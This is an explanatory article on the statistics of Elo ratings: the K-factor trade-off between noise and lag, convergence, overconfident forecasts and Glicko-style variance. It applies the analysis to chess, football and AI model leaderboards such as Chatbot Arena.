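# Elo ratings without uncertainty: what this means for ranking AI systems

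## How Elo turns results into ratings

An Elo rating is a single number that estimates a competitor's strength from the results of head-to-head contests. It was used first for chess players, then for football teams and tennis players, and since 2023 for AI models, which people rank by comparing two models' answers to the same request and picking the better one. The rating is a point estimate with no measure of its likely error, so a rating of 1500 could rest on three results or three thousand. The formula that updates the rating also ignores the number of results behind it, which affects both how ratings behave and how far anyone should trust a ranking built on them.

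The Elo system is named after Arpad Elo, who taught physics at Marquette University and won the Wisconsin chess championship eight times. The US Chess Federation began using the system in 1960. FIDE, the international chess federation, adopted it in 1970 and published its first rating list a year later, with Bobby Fischer ranked first at 2760, according to FIDE's *Anniversary of Arpad Elo*.

The method needed little adaptation to move from chess to AI. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) announced a public website that ranked language models by Elo rating. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a later paper on the project, explains that the site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Each such trial is a comparison, which the site calls a battle. A comparison can also be a game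 or a verdict from a judge model, which is an AI model that grades other models' answers. The arithmetic is always the same because it uses only the names of the two competitors and the result.

### The expected score and the update

The calculation starts with a prediction. If a competitor's rating exceeds its opponent's by $D$ points, its expected score is

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, so $E$ is the probability of winning when draws are impossible. Equal ratings give an $E$ of 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, 200 gives 0.76, and 400 gives 0.91, or odds of ten to one.

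Only the difference $D$ enters the formula, so a rating has meaning only relative to other ratings on the same scale. Adding 1,000 points to every competitor's rating changes no prediction. Whoever runs a ranking therefore has to choose a reference point. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, sets GPT-5.5 (medium) at 1000 on one Elo scale and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (max) at 1600 on another, so a score of 1300 on one has no fixed relation to 1300 on the other.

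After the comparison, each rating moves in proportion to the surprise:

$$R' = R + K(S - E)$$

Here $R$ is the old rating, $R'$ the new one, $S$ the actual score and $K$ the K-factor, a step size in rating points. Suppose a model rated 1500 plays one rated 1600, with $K = 20$. For the lower-rated model, $D = -100$ and the expected score is 0.36; its opponent's is 0.64.

| Result for the model at 1500 | $S - E$ | Its new rating | Opponent's new rating |
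|---|---|---|---|
| Win | +0.64 | 1512.8 | 1587.2 |
| Tie | +0.14 | 1502.8 | 1597.2 |
| Loss | −0.36 | 1492.8 | 1607.2 |

An upset moves both ratings by 12.8 points, while the expected result moves them by 7.2. If the model at 1500 wins 36% of the time, its gains and losses cancel on average and its rating stays about where it is. If it wins half the time, it gains 2.8 points per comparison on average and keeps gaining until the two ratings are equal.

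The formula doesn't set the value of $K$. FIDE (2023) uses 40 for new players until they have completed 30 games, 20 for players rated below 2400, and 10 once a player's published rating reaches 2400. Juniors rated below 2300 keep 40 until the end of the year in which they turn 18. Maitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) generalize this idea in *Empirical parameterization of the Elo Rating System*, with a $K$ that decreases in steps as a player completes more games.

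How much the choice of settings matters seems to depend on the data. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports a study in which Elo rankings of AI models depended heavily on how users configured the system. But Maitra and colleagues tried twelve combinations of K-factors and game thresholds on 4.6 million games of online Ludo and found almost no difference. The F1 score, a zero-to-one measure of how well the ratings picked winners, stayed between 0.548 and 0.554. Ludo is a dice game, though, and tuning the ratings cannot add much when they predict so little.

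### The model behind the formula

The expected-score formula is, up to a change of units, a statistical model called the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each competitor $i$ has a fixed strength $\theta_i$ and that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two strengths, through the logistic function:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

Multiplying every strength by the scale $s = 400/\ln 10$, about 174, gives Elo's formula. A gap of about 174 rating points is therefore one unit of log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing.

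With a model in hand, a statistician would estimate the strengths by maximum likelihood, that is, by choosing the values that make the observed results most probable. For one comparison between A and B, write $p$ for the model's probability that A wins. The log-likelihood of the result is

$$\ell = S\ln p + (1-S)\ln(1-p)$$

Now ask how $\ell$ changes when A's strength goes up a little. The slope of the logistic function is $p(1-p)$, so the chain rule gives

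$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_A} = \left[\frac{S}{p}-\frac{1-S}{1-p}\right]p(1-p) = S - p$$

and the slope for B is the same with the sign reversed. Gradient ascent means taking a small step uphill, in proportion to the slope: $\theta_A$ becomes $\theta_A + \eta(S-p)$ for some step $\eta$. Multiply through by $s$ to return to rating points and the result is exactly the Elo update, with $K = \eta s$. A K-factor of 20 corresponds to a step of about 0.115. Statisticians call the procedure stochastic gradient ascent, because each step follows the slope from a single comparison picked up as it arrives, where ordinary gradient ascent would add up the slopes from all of them.

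*New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (Szczecinski, 2026) sets out this derivation and shows that the match is exact only for the logistic curve. Elo himself used the normal curve, and FIDE's conversion table still does. The two curves hardly differ in practice. For a 400-point lead, FIDE's table gives an expected score of 0.92 and the logistic formula gives 0.91.

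Elo updates a rating using the slope of the log-likelihood, which gives the direction of the change. The curvature, which is $p(1-p)$ for each comparison, measures how precisely the result determines the strength. The standard way to get an error bar is to add up the curvature over many comparisons, but Elo doesn't do this.

Reverse the sign of the log-likelihood, average it over $n$ comparisons, and the result is the log loss, the usual grade for probability forecasts:

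$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum \left[S\ln p + (1-S)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

A lower log loss is better. A forecast of 0.64 scores 0.45 if the favourite wins and 1.02 if it loses. Someone who forecasts 0.5 every time scores $\ln 2$, or 0.693. When competitors are close, even the best possible forecasts don't score much lower than that. If the favourite's true chance is 0.64 in every comparison, a forecaster who knows this still scores 0.653 on average. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) reports a log loss of 0.661 for Elo on about 1.5 million Chatbot Arena battles. Differences between rating systems in the third decimal place can therefore matter. The score is fair only if the forecast is made before the result is known. Elo meets this condition automatically because it updates the ratings only after each comparison.

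### Online and batch ratings

Elo is an online method, meaning it updates the ratings after each comparison and then discards the comparison. This suited chess federations that worked with pocket calculators. It also suits players whose strength changes, because recent results count for more than old ones. A larger $K$ gives recent results even more weight.

A batch method uses all the results together to find the strengths that maximise the total log-likelihood. Because this total is a sum, the order of the results does not affect it, so a model gets the same rating whether its wins came early or late. The plain Bradley-Terry fit also has no K-factor to choose, but it assumes that strengths stay fixed.

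LMArena, the company that grew out of the Chatbot Arena project, describes the trade-off in a note on its scoring methods. It counts the online score's failure to converge as both a benefit and a drawback, because the score adapts when the data change but never settles on the true strengths, even when these exist. The batch score does settle if the strengths are fixed, as they usually are for a frozen model, one whose weights and settings stay the same. LMArena made the same point in December 2023 when it moved its leaderboard from online Elo to a batch fit, since it held the whole history of battles and most of the models were static.

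Some AI rankings still use the name "Elo" for scores computed with a different method. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly digest of the Arena rankings, listed Claude Fable 5 in September at an "ELO" of 1507 ± 5 from 27,189 votes. The software behind those rankings, which LMArena published as Arena-Rank, fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the battles at once and computes a 95% confidence interval for each score (a range from a method that covers the true value in 95% of repeated samples). LMArena then stretches and shifts the fitted strengths into the range of chess ratings, a step it calls "purely cosmetic". Scale AI's *Methodology* describes "Elo-scale" rankings that also come from a Bradley-Terry fit, and Artificial Analysis computes one of its "Elo" scores with a variant called Crowd-BT, which also accounts for the quality of each judge.

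Criticism of Elo's step size, or of its sensitivity to the order of games, does not apply to a batch score that is also called Elo. A ± figure beside an "Elo" score on a leaderboard did not come from Elo's update, which produces no such figure.

### What a rating of 1500 leaves out

Suppose two models are both rated 1500 in an online Elo system, one after 3 comparisons and the other after 3,000. Each rating is a single number, so it doesn't show how many comparisons the model has had, which opponents it faced, or when.

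The two ratings rest on very different amounts of evidence. If the opponents are evenly matched with the model and their strengths are already known, the standard error of a maximum-likelihood estimate is about $2s/\sqrt{n}$ points. This is roughly 200 points after 3 comparisons, though the formula is crude for so few, and 6 points after 3,000. The rating based on 3 comparisons may also still be close to its starting value. If it began at 1500 and $K$ is 20, three straight wins over opponents rated 1500 would have raised it only to 1529.

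If both models now beat an opponent rated 1600, both ratings rise to 1512.8. For the newcomer this is a small change, given that its true strength could easily be 200 points away. For the veteran it is a large one, because a single vote has moved its rating by twice the standard error achievable with 3,000 comparisons. The win also adds the same number of points whether the opponent's 1600 rating rests on 3 comparisons or 3,000.

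Elo's system treats all ratings as equally precise, which Glickman (2000) calls its "fundamental weakness" in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*. As a result, ratings fail to stabilise even when the results are enough to estimate a player's skill well. Glickman pointed to online chess servers where ratings could change drastically within a couple of hours of play.

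FIDE's schedule of K-factors is a partial remedy because it moves a newcomer's rating in bigger steps. But the number of games played is not part of the rating, and it changes the K-factor only at a threshold of 30 games. The schedule also adjusts for the player's own inexperience but not the opponent's. Glicko and TrueSkill, two Bayesian successors to Elo, instead store a variance with every rating.

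Ratings contain errors whether or not they are reported with error bars, and these errors have different causes and remedies. Estimation noise comes from chance in individual results. A model that would win half its comparisons in the long run has about a one in six chance of winning seven or more of its first ten. Drift is a real change in strength, as when a company updates a hosted model without changing its name. Misspecification is a mismatch between the assumed statistical model and how the data arise. For example, if A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, no three ratings can reproduce the pattern.

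More comparisons reduce estimation noise, at least when the ratings are fitted to all results at once. They don't help with drift if the extra comparisons are old, and if the model is misspecified, they only estimate a compromise more precisely.

Tang and colleagues found evidence of misspecification in all eight datasets they tested, which ranged from chess and tennis to Chatbot Arena. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each dataset, added extra terms that would be useless if the model were true, and checked whether the fit improved by more than chance allows. The evidence was weakest for the Arena data, with a p-value of 0.001, and the researchers got that result only after finding nothing with the usual extra terms and constructing others. The Arena data also contains 1.5 million battles, enough for such a test to detect departures too small to matter much for prediction.

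## What a fixed step size costs in noise and lag

Anyone who sets a single K-factor for a whole ranking has to trade speed against steadiness. With a large K, a misplaced rating soon reaches about the right level and then keeps bouncing around it. With a small K it hardly bounces, but it can take hundreds of games to arrive. The case against one K for everybody goes like this:

1. The best step for a rating depends on how uncertain that rating is.
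2. Elo keeps no record of that uncertainty.
3. So any single K is too slow for some competitors and too jumpy for others.

The best step size depends on how uncertain a model's rating is, but the Elo update formula doesn't account for that uncertainty. Suppose a model plays an even match against an opponent of known strength. If the standard deviation of the model's rating is 200 points, a step of roughly 170 points minimises the expected squared error after the game. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the best step is about 2 points.

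Szczecinski and Tihon (2021), in *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating*, make the same connection in the opposite direction, starting from a Kalman filter, a method that tracks a changing quantity through noisy measurements and stores a variance for it. Holding that variance constant and dropping a curvature term turns the filter into Elo, with K in the variance's place. This also explains why many rating systems reduce K after a player has completed many games, since the variance has fallen by then.

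The conclusion also requires that competitors differ in how uncertain their ratings are. If everyone had played regularly for years and their skill drifted at the same rate, one K could suit them all. *How to extend Elo* (Ingram, 2021) justifies Elo on roughly these grounds, by linking it to a steady-state Kalman filter, in which the variance no longer changes. A ranking of AI models is far from that state, because new models keep joining others that already have thousands of votes.

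### How fast an error fades and how much noise remains

Suppose a competitor's rating is $d_0$ points away from its true strength, and its opponents are about equally strong and correctly rated. Near even odds, each point of error changes the expected score by $1/(4s)$. The average update therefore removes a fraction $K/(4s)$ of the error, and after $n$ of the competitor's own games the error that remains is

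$$d_n \approx d_0\,e^{-n/\tau}, \qquad \tau = \frac{4s}{K}$$

The time constant $\tau$ is the number of games in which the error falls to 37% of its starting size.

Meanwhile, luck keeps adding new error. In an even game without draws, the result always differs from the expected score by 0.5, so each update adds $K^2/4$ to the variance of the rating. The pull towards the true strength removes a fraction $K/(2s)$ of the variance already there. The two effects balance when the variance is

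$$V \approx \frac{sK}{2}$$

Szczecinski gives both formulas, which simplify the longer analysis in *Stochastic analysis of the Elo rating algorithm in round-robin tournaments* (Zanco, Szczecinski and colleagues, 2022). The table applies the formulas to three values of K.

| K | Standard deviation after convergence (points) | Time constant (own games) | Left of a 200-point error after 100 games | Games a batch fit needs for the same precision |
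|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19 | 174 | 112 | 347 |
| 16 | 37 | 43 | 20 | 87 |
| 32 | 53 | 22 | 2 | 43 |

The last column compares the noise with the standard error of a batch fit, which is about $2s/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ evenly matched games. The two are equal when $n = 8s/K$, so at K = 32 an Elo rating is no more precise than a batch estimate from 43 games, even if the model has played 3,000.

Now take a new model that enters an arena 200 points below its true strength. At K = 4 it is still about 112 points too low after 100 games, while at K = 32 the starting error is down to about 2 points. But the noise at K = 32 is much larger, so the best choice depends on when someone looks at the ranking. Combining the remaining starting error with the noise that has built up gives these typical (root-mean-square) errors:

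| Games played | K = 4 | K = 16 | K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 178 | 129 | 93 |
| 100 | 114 | 42 | 53 |
| 1,000 | 19 | 37 | 53 |

Each of the three K values performs best in one row of the table. If an arena kept K at 32 to benefit new models, its established models would have nearly three times the error they would have at K = 4.

Szczecinski checked the variance formula in a simulation of 30 players with fixed strengths and random pairings, repeated 200 times. With K chosen at random from 10, 20 and 30 (20 on average), the formula predicted a variance of 1,740 and the simulation gave 1,762. With K fixed at 60, the formula predicted 5,220 and the simulation gave 5,807. The formula should underestimate the variance somewhat at the larger K, because $sK/2$ omits a correction that grows with K.

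The time constant is less robust, because it assumes near-even games. The fuller analysis by Zanco and colleagues implies that, with random pairings, convergence slows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+v}$, where $v$ is the variance of the true strengths in squared log-odds units. If strengths have a standard deviation of 300 points, the time constant doubles. Convergence slows because neither rating moves much when the favourite wins a lopsided game as expected. The long-run noise hardly changes, because the results of lopsided games are also less random.

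### Thirty games are often not enough

A common belief in sports rating is that a rating converges after about 30 matches. Aldous (2017), in *Elo Ratings and the Sports Model*, calls this a "much-copied" claim and reports a simulation study that casts doubt on it. Zanco and colleagues call the belief misleading, because the speed depends on the step and no finite number of games can guarantee convergence. By the near-even formula, 30 games leave 18% of the starting error at K = 40, 42% at K = 20 and 65% at K = 10. Szczecinski's rule of thumb is to wait two to three time constants, or about 70 to 104 games at K = 20. (For K = 60 the paper prints 35 to 50 games, but its formula gives 23 to 35.)

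Zanco and colleagues ran Elo on ten seasons of Italy's top volleyball league, giving every team the same rating at the start of each season. Each team played only 22 to 28 regular-season games. With a step equivalent to a K of about 17, which is inside the range that chess and football federations use, the ratings had not converged by the end of the season. A step equivalent to about 150 worked much better, and the ratings converged in time. At about 430, the ratings were so noisy that extra games brought little or no improvement. The best step was far larger than any used in chess because the teams differed widely in strength and the season was too short for small steps to separate their ratings.

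International football has the same problem on a longer timescale. Since 2018, FIFA has ranked men's national teams with an Elo-type formula whose K depends on the importance of the match. Szczecinski found that no team had played a full time constant of matches by 2020. By July 2024, after six years and 5,719 matches, 80% of teams had still played less than one time constant, and 98% had played less than two. Weaker teams seldom qualify for the matches with a large K, and a friendly has a K of only 5 or 10. On FIFA's scale, which uses 600 where chess uses 400, a K of 10 gives a time constant of about 104 matches, so a team that played ten friendlies a year would need more than a decade to complete one.

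Ratings in this condition have little noise but still contain a lot of error from their starting values. They are stable, but that is weak evidence that they are accurate.

### When true strength drifts

So far the true strength has stayed still. Suppose instead that it moves before each game by a random step with mean zero and standard deviation $c$ points, and keep the assumptions of near-even odds and a known opponent. Each game now adds $c^2$ to the variance of the error as well as the $K^2/4$ that comes from luck. The balance becomes

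$$V\,\frac{K}{2s} \approx \frac{K^2}{4} + c^2$$

and therefore

$$V \approx \frac{sK}{2} + \frac{2sc^2}{K}$$

The first term is estimation noise, which grows with K, and the second is lag, which shrinks with K. Setting the derivative with respect to K to zero gives $K = 2c$, where the two terms are equal and the total variance is $2sc$.

For a competitor whose strength wanders by 2 points per game, the best constant K is 4, and the rating's standard deviation is then about 26 points. If the strength wanders by 8 points, the best K is 16 and the standard deviation is 53. A K of 20, which FIDE uses for most established players, would be ideal for a strength that wanders by 10 points per game, or typically 100 points over 100 games. That seems a lot for an adult chess player. Draws make results less noisy and so favour a larger K. If half of all games are drawn, a K of 20 suits a strength that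 wanders by about 7 points per game, which still seems high.

Setting K modestly above or below its best value adds little error. Using twice or half the best value raises the standard deviation of the error by 12%, and using four times or a quarter of it raises the standard deviation by 46%. This may help explain why Maitra and colleagues saw so little difference between the settings they tried on online Ludo.

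Errors in opponents' ratings add little noise if they are independent. When those ratings are typically off by 40 points, each update is only about 1% noisier. But if a whole group of opponents is overrated, the errors don't average out, and everyone who plays them gains too many points.

Steady improvement is harder to track than random wandering. If a player improves by $g$ points every game, the rating eventually lags by about $4sg/K$ points. For a gain of 1 point per game, the lag is 69 points at K = 10, 35 at K = 20 and 17 at K = 40. This is one reason to give juniors a larger K. The rule $K = 2c$ no longer applies, because the squared lag is proportional to $1/K^2$ rather than $1/K$ as it is for a random walk. For a player gaining 1 point per game, the sum of noise and squared lag is smallest when K is about 22.

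General work on methods with a constant step size has found the same pattern. *Tracking Performance of Online Stochastic Learners* (2020) shows that the penalty for drift scales inversely with the step size when the drift averages zero, and inversely with its square when the drift has a direction. *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (2021) points out that no step size can bring the combined error from noise and drift arbitrarily close to zero. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) bounds the total error with terms for the starting error, the noise and the lag, and only the noise term grows with the step size. For Elo itself, *Matrix concentration inequalities for time-inhomogeneous Markov chains* (2026) proves that ratings can follow changing strengths as long as the strengths do not change too fast.

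### A frozen model has no ideal constant K

For a frozen model, $c$ is zero and the formula gives a best K of zero, but a rating with K = 0 never leaves its starting value. With any positive K, the rating eventually reaches the right level and then carries noise of $sK/2$ for as long as the comparisons continue. Lowering K always reduces that noise, but it also means a badly placed newcomer's rating takes longer to correct. Zanco and colleagues likewise derive that, in a tournament with fixed strengths, the best constant step shrinks as the planned number of games grows. Chan (2022), in *MSE-optimal K-factor of the Elo rating system for round-robin tournament*, also chooses K by minimising the mean squared error, whereas most federations have relied on trial and error or rules of thumb.

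*Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* (Cortez and Tossounian, 2024) treats the ratings as a random process with a stationary distribution. In the long run, the ratings keep fluctuating, but the pattern of fluctuation stays the same. One step in the analysis takes two lists of ratings with different starting values and updates both with the same result. If K is small enough, the update never moves the lists further apart. In this way the effect of the starting values fades, though chance in the latest results continues to move the ratings.

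A K that shrinks over time avoids this, provided it doesn't shrink too fast. *LigBench* (2026), a benchmark for research ideas written by AI models, multiplies K by a constant factor below one after each update. Its proof of convergence relies on the steps having a finite sum. A finite sum makes the scores settle, but it also limits how far a score can move, so a score that starts too far from its true value will never reach it.

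The other remedy is to keep K constant and average the ratings over time. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti, 2024) proves that, if strengths are fixed and ratings are capped, the time-averaged ratings come close to the true strengths once an initial period is discarded. Over a wide range of conditions, this guarantee matches the known guarantees for batch maximum likelihood, apart from logarithmic factors.

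Successive ratings are correlated over about $\tau$ games, so the average over $N$ games has a variance of about $2V\tau/N$. Substituting $V = sK/2$ and $\tau = 4s/K$ gives $4s^2/N$. The K-factor cancels out, leaving a standard error of about $2s/\sqrt{N}$, the same as for the batch fit. Over 3,000 even games, this is about 6 points, while the latest rating at K = 20 has a standard deviation of about 42.

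The average has to cover many time constants, though. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) ranks methods for estimating how uncertain a language model's answer is. It runs 100,000 comparisons at K = 2, then averages the ratings over the last 1,000. The time constant at K = 2 is about 347 games, but with ten methods, each would take part in only about 200 of those last 1,000 comparisons, so the average would remove little of the noise. Because the methods do not change, the average could have started much earlier with no drawback. The noise is already small at this K, about 13 points by the formula, but the spread of the last 1,000 ratings would understate it.

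### How large a lead has to be

When two ratings each have an independent error with variance $sK/2$, the gap between them has an error variance of $sK$. If one competitor leads by $z$ points, the chance that it is truly the stronger of the two is about

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{z}{\sqrt{sK}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A lead of $\sqrt{sK}$ points gives 84%, and half that lead gives 69%. Szczecinski proposes $\sqrt{sK}$ as the smallest lead that justifies calling one player better. For K = 20 the paper prints a threshold of 90 points, but the formula gives 59. The thresholds for K = 4, 16 and 32 are 26, 53 and 75 points.

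This is a lenient standard, since a competitor whose lead is right at the threshold would actually be the weaker one about one time in six. At K = 20, a 97.5% chance that the leader is stronger requires a lead of 116 points. The calculation also assumes that ratings have converged and strengths are fixed. If strengths drift, lag adds to the error. When K = 20 is the best constant value, lag doubles the variance and raises the threshold from 59 points to 83. The formula also ignores how close together the competitors' true strengths are. If those strengths have a standard deviation of 123 points, as in Szczecinski's simulation, an 84% chance at K = 60 requires a lead of about 118 points, compared with 102 under the formula.

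Under this rule, Elo ratings support little of the ranking among the very top chess players. Szczecinski found that neighbours in the top 20 of FIDE's March 2026 list were less than 20 points apart, too close to declare with confidence who is best. The paper takes 16 as FIDE's smallest K, but FIDE's rules set K at 10 for players who have reached 2400, which lowers the threshold from 53 points to 42. If half of their games are drawn, the threshold falls further, to about 29, and a 20-point lead gives the higher-rated player about a 75% chance of being the stronger one. Neighbours on the list therefore still can't be ranked with confidence, though players many places apart may well differ by more than the threshold.

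### Why noisy ratings overstate the favourite's chances

The expected-score formula is defined for the true gap in strength between two competitors, but forecasters have only the gap in ratings. Using the rating gap instead makes their predictions overconfident, for two reasons.

A large rating gap is usually partly due to luck. True strengths cluster around the middle, so among pairs listed 200 points apart, luck has widened the gap more often than it has narrowed it. The true gap is therefore smaller than 200 points on average.

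The other reason would apply even if the rating gap were right on average. Suppose the estimated gap is 200 points, but the true gap is equally likely to be 100 or 300. The formula gives the favourite a 0.76 chance of winning. The true chance is 0.64 if the gap is 100 and 0.85 if it is 300, which averages to 0.74. The average is lower because the logistic curve flattens as the gap grows, so an extra 100 points raises the favourite's chance by less than losing 100 points lowers it.

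Szczecinski corrects for both effects by dividing the rating gap by a factor before putting it into the formula:

$$\beta = a\sqrt{1+\frac{2V}{a\,(1.6\,s)^2}}, \qquad a = 1+\frac{V}{V_\theta}$$

$V$ is the error variance of a rating, and $V_\theta$ is the variance of competitors' true strengths. The 1.6 comes from approximating the logistic curve with a normal one. The factor $a$ corrects for the exaggerated gaps, and the square root accounts for the remaining uncertainty.

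With the strengths in Szczecinski's simulation, the formula gives a factor of about 1.14 at K = 20 (the paper prints 1.10) and 1.41 at K = 60. These factors lower a 200-point favourite's chance from 0.76 to 0.73 at K = 20 and to 0.69 at K = 60. Choosing the factor that best fits past results, instead of using the formula, gave averages of 1.13 and 1.45. To two decimals, log loss stayed at 0.59 at K = 20 and improved from 0.62 to 0.60 at K = 60. Szczecinski also cites Sonas (2011), who estimated a factor of about 1.25 by comparing actual scores with rating gaps but did not trace it to noise in the ratings.

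Rescaling changes the forecasts but not the ranking, because dividing every gap by the same number keeps the ratings in the same order. Using the new scale inside Elo's update would not help, since it would only stretch the ratings. The fitted factor can also be used to check whether ratings have converged. If ratings start close together and have not had time to spread out, the gaps between them are too small, and the best factor can fall below one. In the FIFA data, the fitted scale was smaller than the theory predicts for converged ratings, which agrees with the count of time constants.

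A single factor still shrinks every gap by the same proportion. A 200-point gap between two newcomers should be shrunk far more than the same gap between two models with thousands of comparisons each, but the ratings alone don't show how many comparisons each model has had.

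## How Glicko and TrueSkill use variance

A rating system can distinguish newcomers from well-measured competitors if it stores the uncertainty in each rating. Glicko, which Mark Glickman designed in the mid-1990s, stores a rating deviation (RD), the standard deviation of a competitor's strength given the results so far. TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers built to match players on Xbox Live, stores the same quantity as $\sigma$. In both systems, this uncertainty scales how much new results change the rating, so nobody has to choose a K-factor.

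### Strength as a random walk

Both systems can use the same picture of how strength changes. Between one rating period and the next, a competitor's strength moves by a random amount with mean zero and variance $c^2$:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + e_t, \qquad e_t \sim N(0, c^2)$$

A competitor's strength $\theta_t$ can't be observed directly, but each result gives noisy evidence of the gap between two competitors' strengths. The system summarises what the results imply about one competitor's strength as a normal distribution, which statisticians call a belief. Its mean $\mu$ is the rating, and its variance $\sigma^2$ is the square of the RD.

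The belief then alternates between two steps, which *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* (Duffield, Power and Rimella, 2023) calls "propagate" and "assimilate". The propagate step accounts for the passage of time. The mean stays the same, because the random walk is as likely to go up as down, and the variance grows from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2 + c^2$.

Assimilating means taking in a result. Suppose for a moment that a game gave a direct numerical reading $z$ of a player's strength, with error variance $v$. The best way to combine it with the existing belief is to weight each by its precision, which is one divided by its variance:

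$$\frac{1}{\sigma'^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{v}, \qquad \mu' = \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+v}\,(z-\mu)$$

This is the Kalman filter for a single quantity. The rating moves most of the way to $z$ when the belief is vague compared with the reading, and hardly moves when the belief is much more precise.

A win or a loss is not a number on the rating scale, but the log-likelihood can stand in for one. By Bayes' rule, the log of the updated belief is, up to a constant,

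$$-\frac{(\theta-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \ell(\theta)$$

Start at $\theta = \mu$ and take one Newton step, which moves by the slope divided by the curvature. The old belief has no slope at its own peak, and it contributes $1/\sigma^2$ to the curvature. The result contributes a slope of $(S-E)/s$ and a curvature of $E(1-E)/s^2$. For an opponent of known strength this gives

$$\sigma'^2 = \left[\frac{1}{\sigma^2} + \frac{E(1-E)}{s^2}\right]^{-1}, \qquad \mu' = \mu + \frac{\sigma'^2}{s}\,(S-E)$$

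The formula for $\mu'$ is Elo's update with $K = \sigma'^2/s$. The curvature, which Elo discards, reduces the variance here. In an even game, $E(1-E)$ is one quarter, so a single result carries as much information as a direct measurement with a standard deviation of $2s$, or 347 points.

Without the widening step, the variance could only fall. *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* (2021) warns that it would eventually become too small for ratings to change substantially. That is a fault when players improve, but it is right for a frozen model. The paper also compares Glicko, which adds variance in proportion to elapsed time, with the programming-contest sites Codeforces and TopCoder, which add it only when a player competes.

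### Glicko's formulas and a worked example

In practice the opponents' strengths are uncertain too, and Glicko handles several games at once. It divides time into rating periods and treats all the games in one period as simultaneous. Glickman, in *Glicko-Boost*, restates the formulas with an extra term for the advantage of playing white. Without that term they are

$$q = \frac{\ln 10}{400} = \frac{1}{s} \approx 0.00576, \qquad g(RD) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+3q^2RD^2/\pi^2}}$$

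$$E_j = \frac{1}{1+10^{-g(RD_j)(r-r_j)/400}}, \qquad d^2 = \left[q^2\sum_j g(RD_j)^2E_j(1-E_j)\right]^{-1}$$

$$RD' = \sqrt{\left(\frac{1}{RD^2}+\frac{1}{d^2}\right)^{-1}}, \qquad r' = r + q\,RD'^2\sum_j g(RD_j)(S_j-E_j)$$

Here $r$ and $RD$ belong to the player, $r_j$ and $RD_j$ belong to opponent $j$, and $S_j$ is the score in the game against $j$. The quantity $d^2$ corresponds to $v$, the error variance of the period's games taken together, and $g$ gives less weight to a game against an opponent whose rating is uncertain.

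At the start of each period, the RD grows with the number of periods $t$ since the player last competed, up to the value for a newcomer:

$$RD \leftarrow \min\left(\sqrt{RD^2+c^2t},\ 350\right)$$

In Glicko, new players start with a rating of 1500 and a rating deviation (RD) of 350. The constant $c$ sets how quickly RD grows while a player is idle. One way to choose it is to decide how long an idle player's rating should take to become as uncertain as a new player's. If an RD of 50 should grow to 350 over 100 rating periods, $c^2$ must be 1,200, so $c$ is about 35 points.

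In *Glicko Rating System*, Needham (2013) works through the example from Glickman's document in code. A player rated 1500 with an RD of 200 beats the weakest of three opponents and loses to the other two.

| Opponent's rating | Opponent's RD | Result | $g$ | $E$ | Effect on rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1400 | 30 | Win | 0.995 | 0.639 | +47.4 |
| 1550 | 100 | Loss | 0.953 | 0.432 | −54.3 |
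| 1700 | 300 | Loss | 0.724 | 0.303 | −28.9 |

For the three games, $d^2 \approx 53{,}700$, so together they provide as much information as one direct measurement of the player's strength with a standard deviation of about 232 points. Combining that with the old RD of 200 gives a new RD of 151.4, and the rating falls to 1464.1.

A player's RD can rise even over a period in which they play games. ICCF (2025), the body that runs international correspondence chess, uses an extended form of Glicko and gives an example of a player rated 1900 with an RD of 80. After a win, a draw and a loss, the RD falls to 78. It then rises to 82 for the next period, because the passage of time adds more uncertainty than the three games removed.

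### How far one result moves a rating

When a player faces one equally rated opponent whose strength is well known, Glicko's formulas reduce to an Elo update whose step size depends only on the player's rating deviation (RD). A chess-server help page at Unix-AG calls this step size the K factor for the game.

| RD before the game | Step (points) | Gain from a win | RD after the game |
|---|---|---|---|
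| 350 | 350 | 175 | 247 |
| 200 | 173 | 86 | 173 |
| 100 | 53 | 27 | 96 |
| 50 | 14 | 7 | 49.5 |
| 30 | 5 | 2.6 | 29.9 |

A newcomer's RD of 350 is close to the 347-point error of one even game, so the starting belief counts for about as much as one result. After $n$ such games with no drift, the RD is about $347/\sqrt{n+1}$ and the step is about $695/(n+1)$. The steps shrink, but their sum has no limit, so a badly placed newcomer can always reach the right level. Steps that shrink by a constant factor each time, as in LigBench, have a finite sum and so don't guarantee this.

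By this formula, a newcomer needs 12 games to bring the RD below 100. *ChessArena* (2025), which rates language models by having them play chess, reports about 30 games for the same threshold. Twelve is a lower limit because the calculation assumes that every opponent is as strong as the newcomer and has a perfectly known rating. At a gap of 400 points, $E(1-E)$ falls from 0.25 to 0.083, so three games provide as much information as one game between equals.

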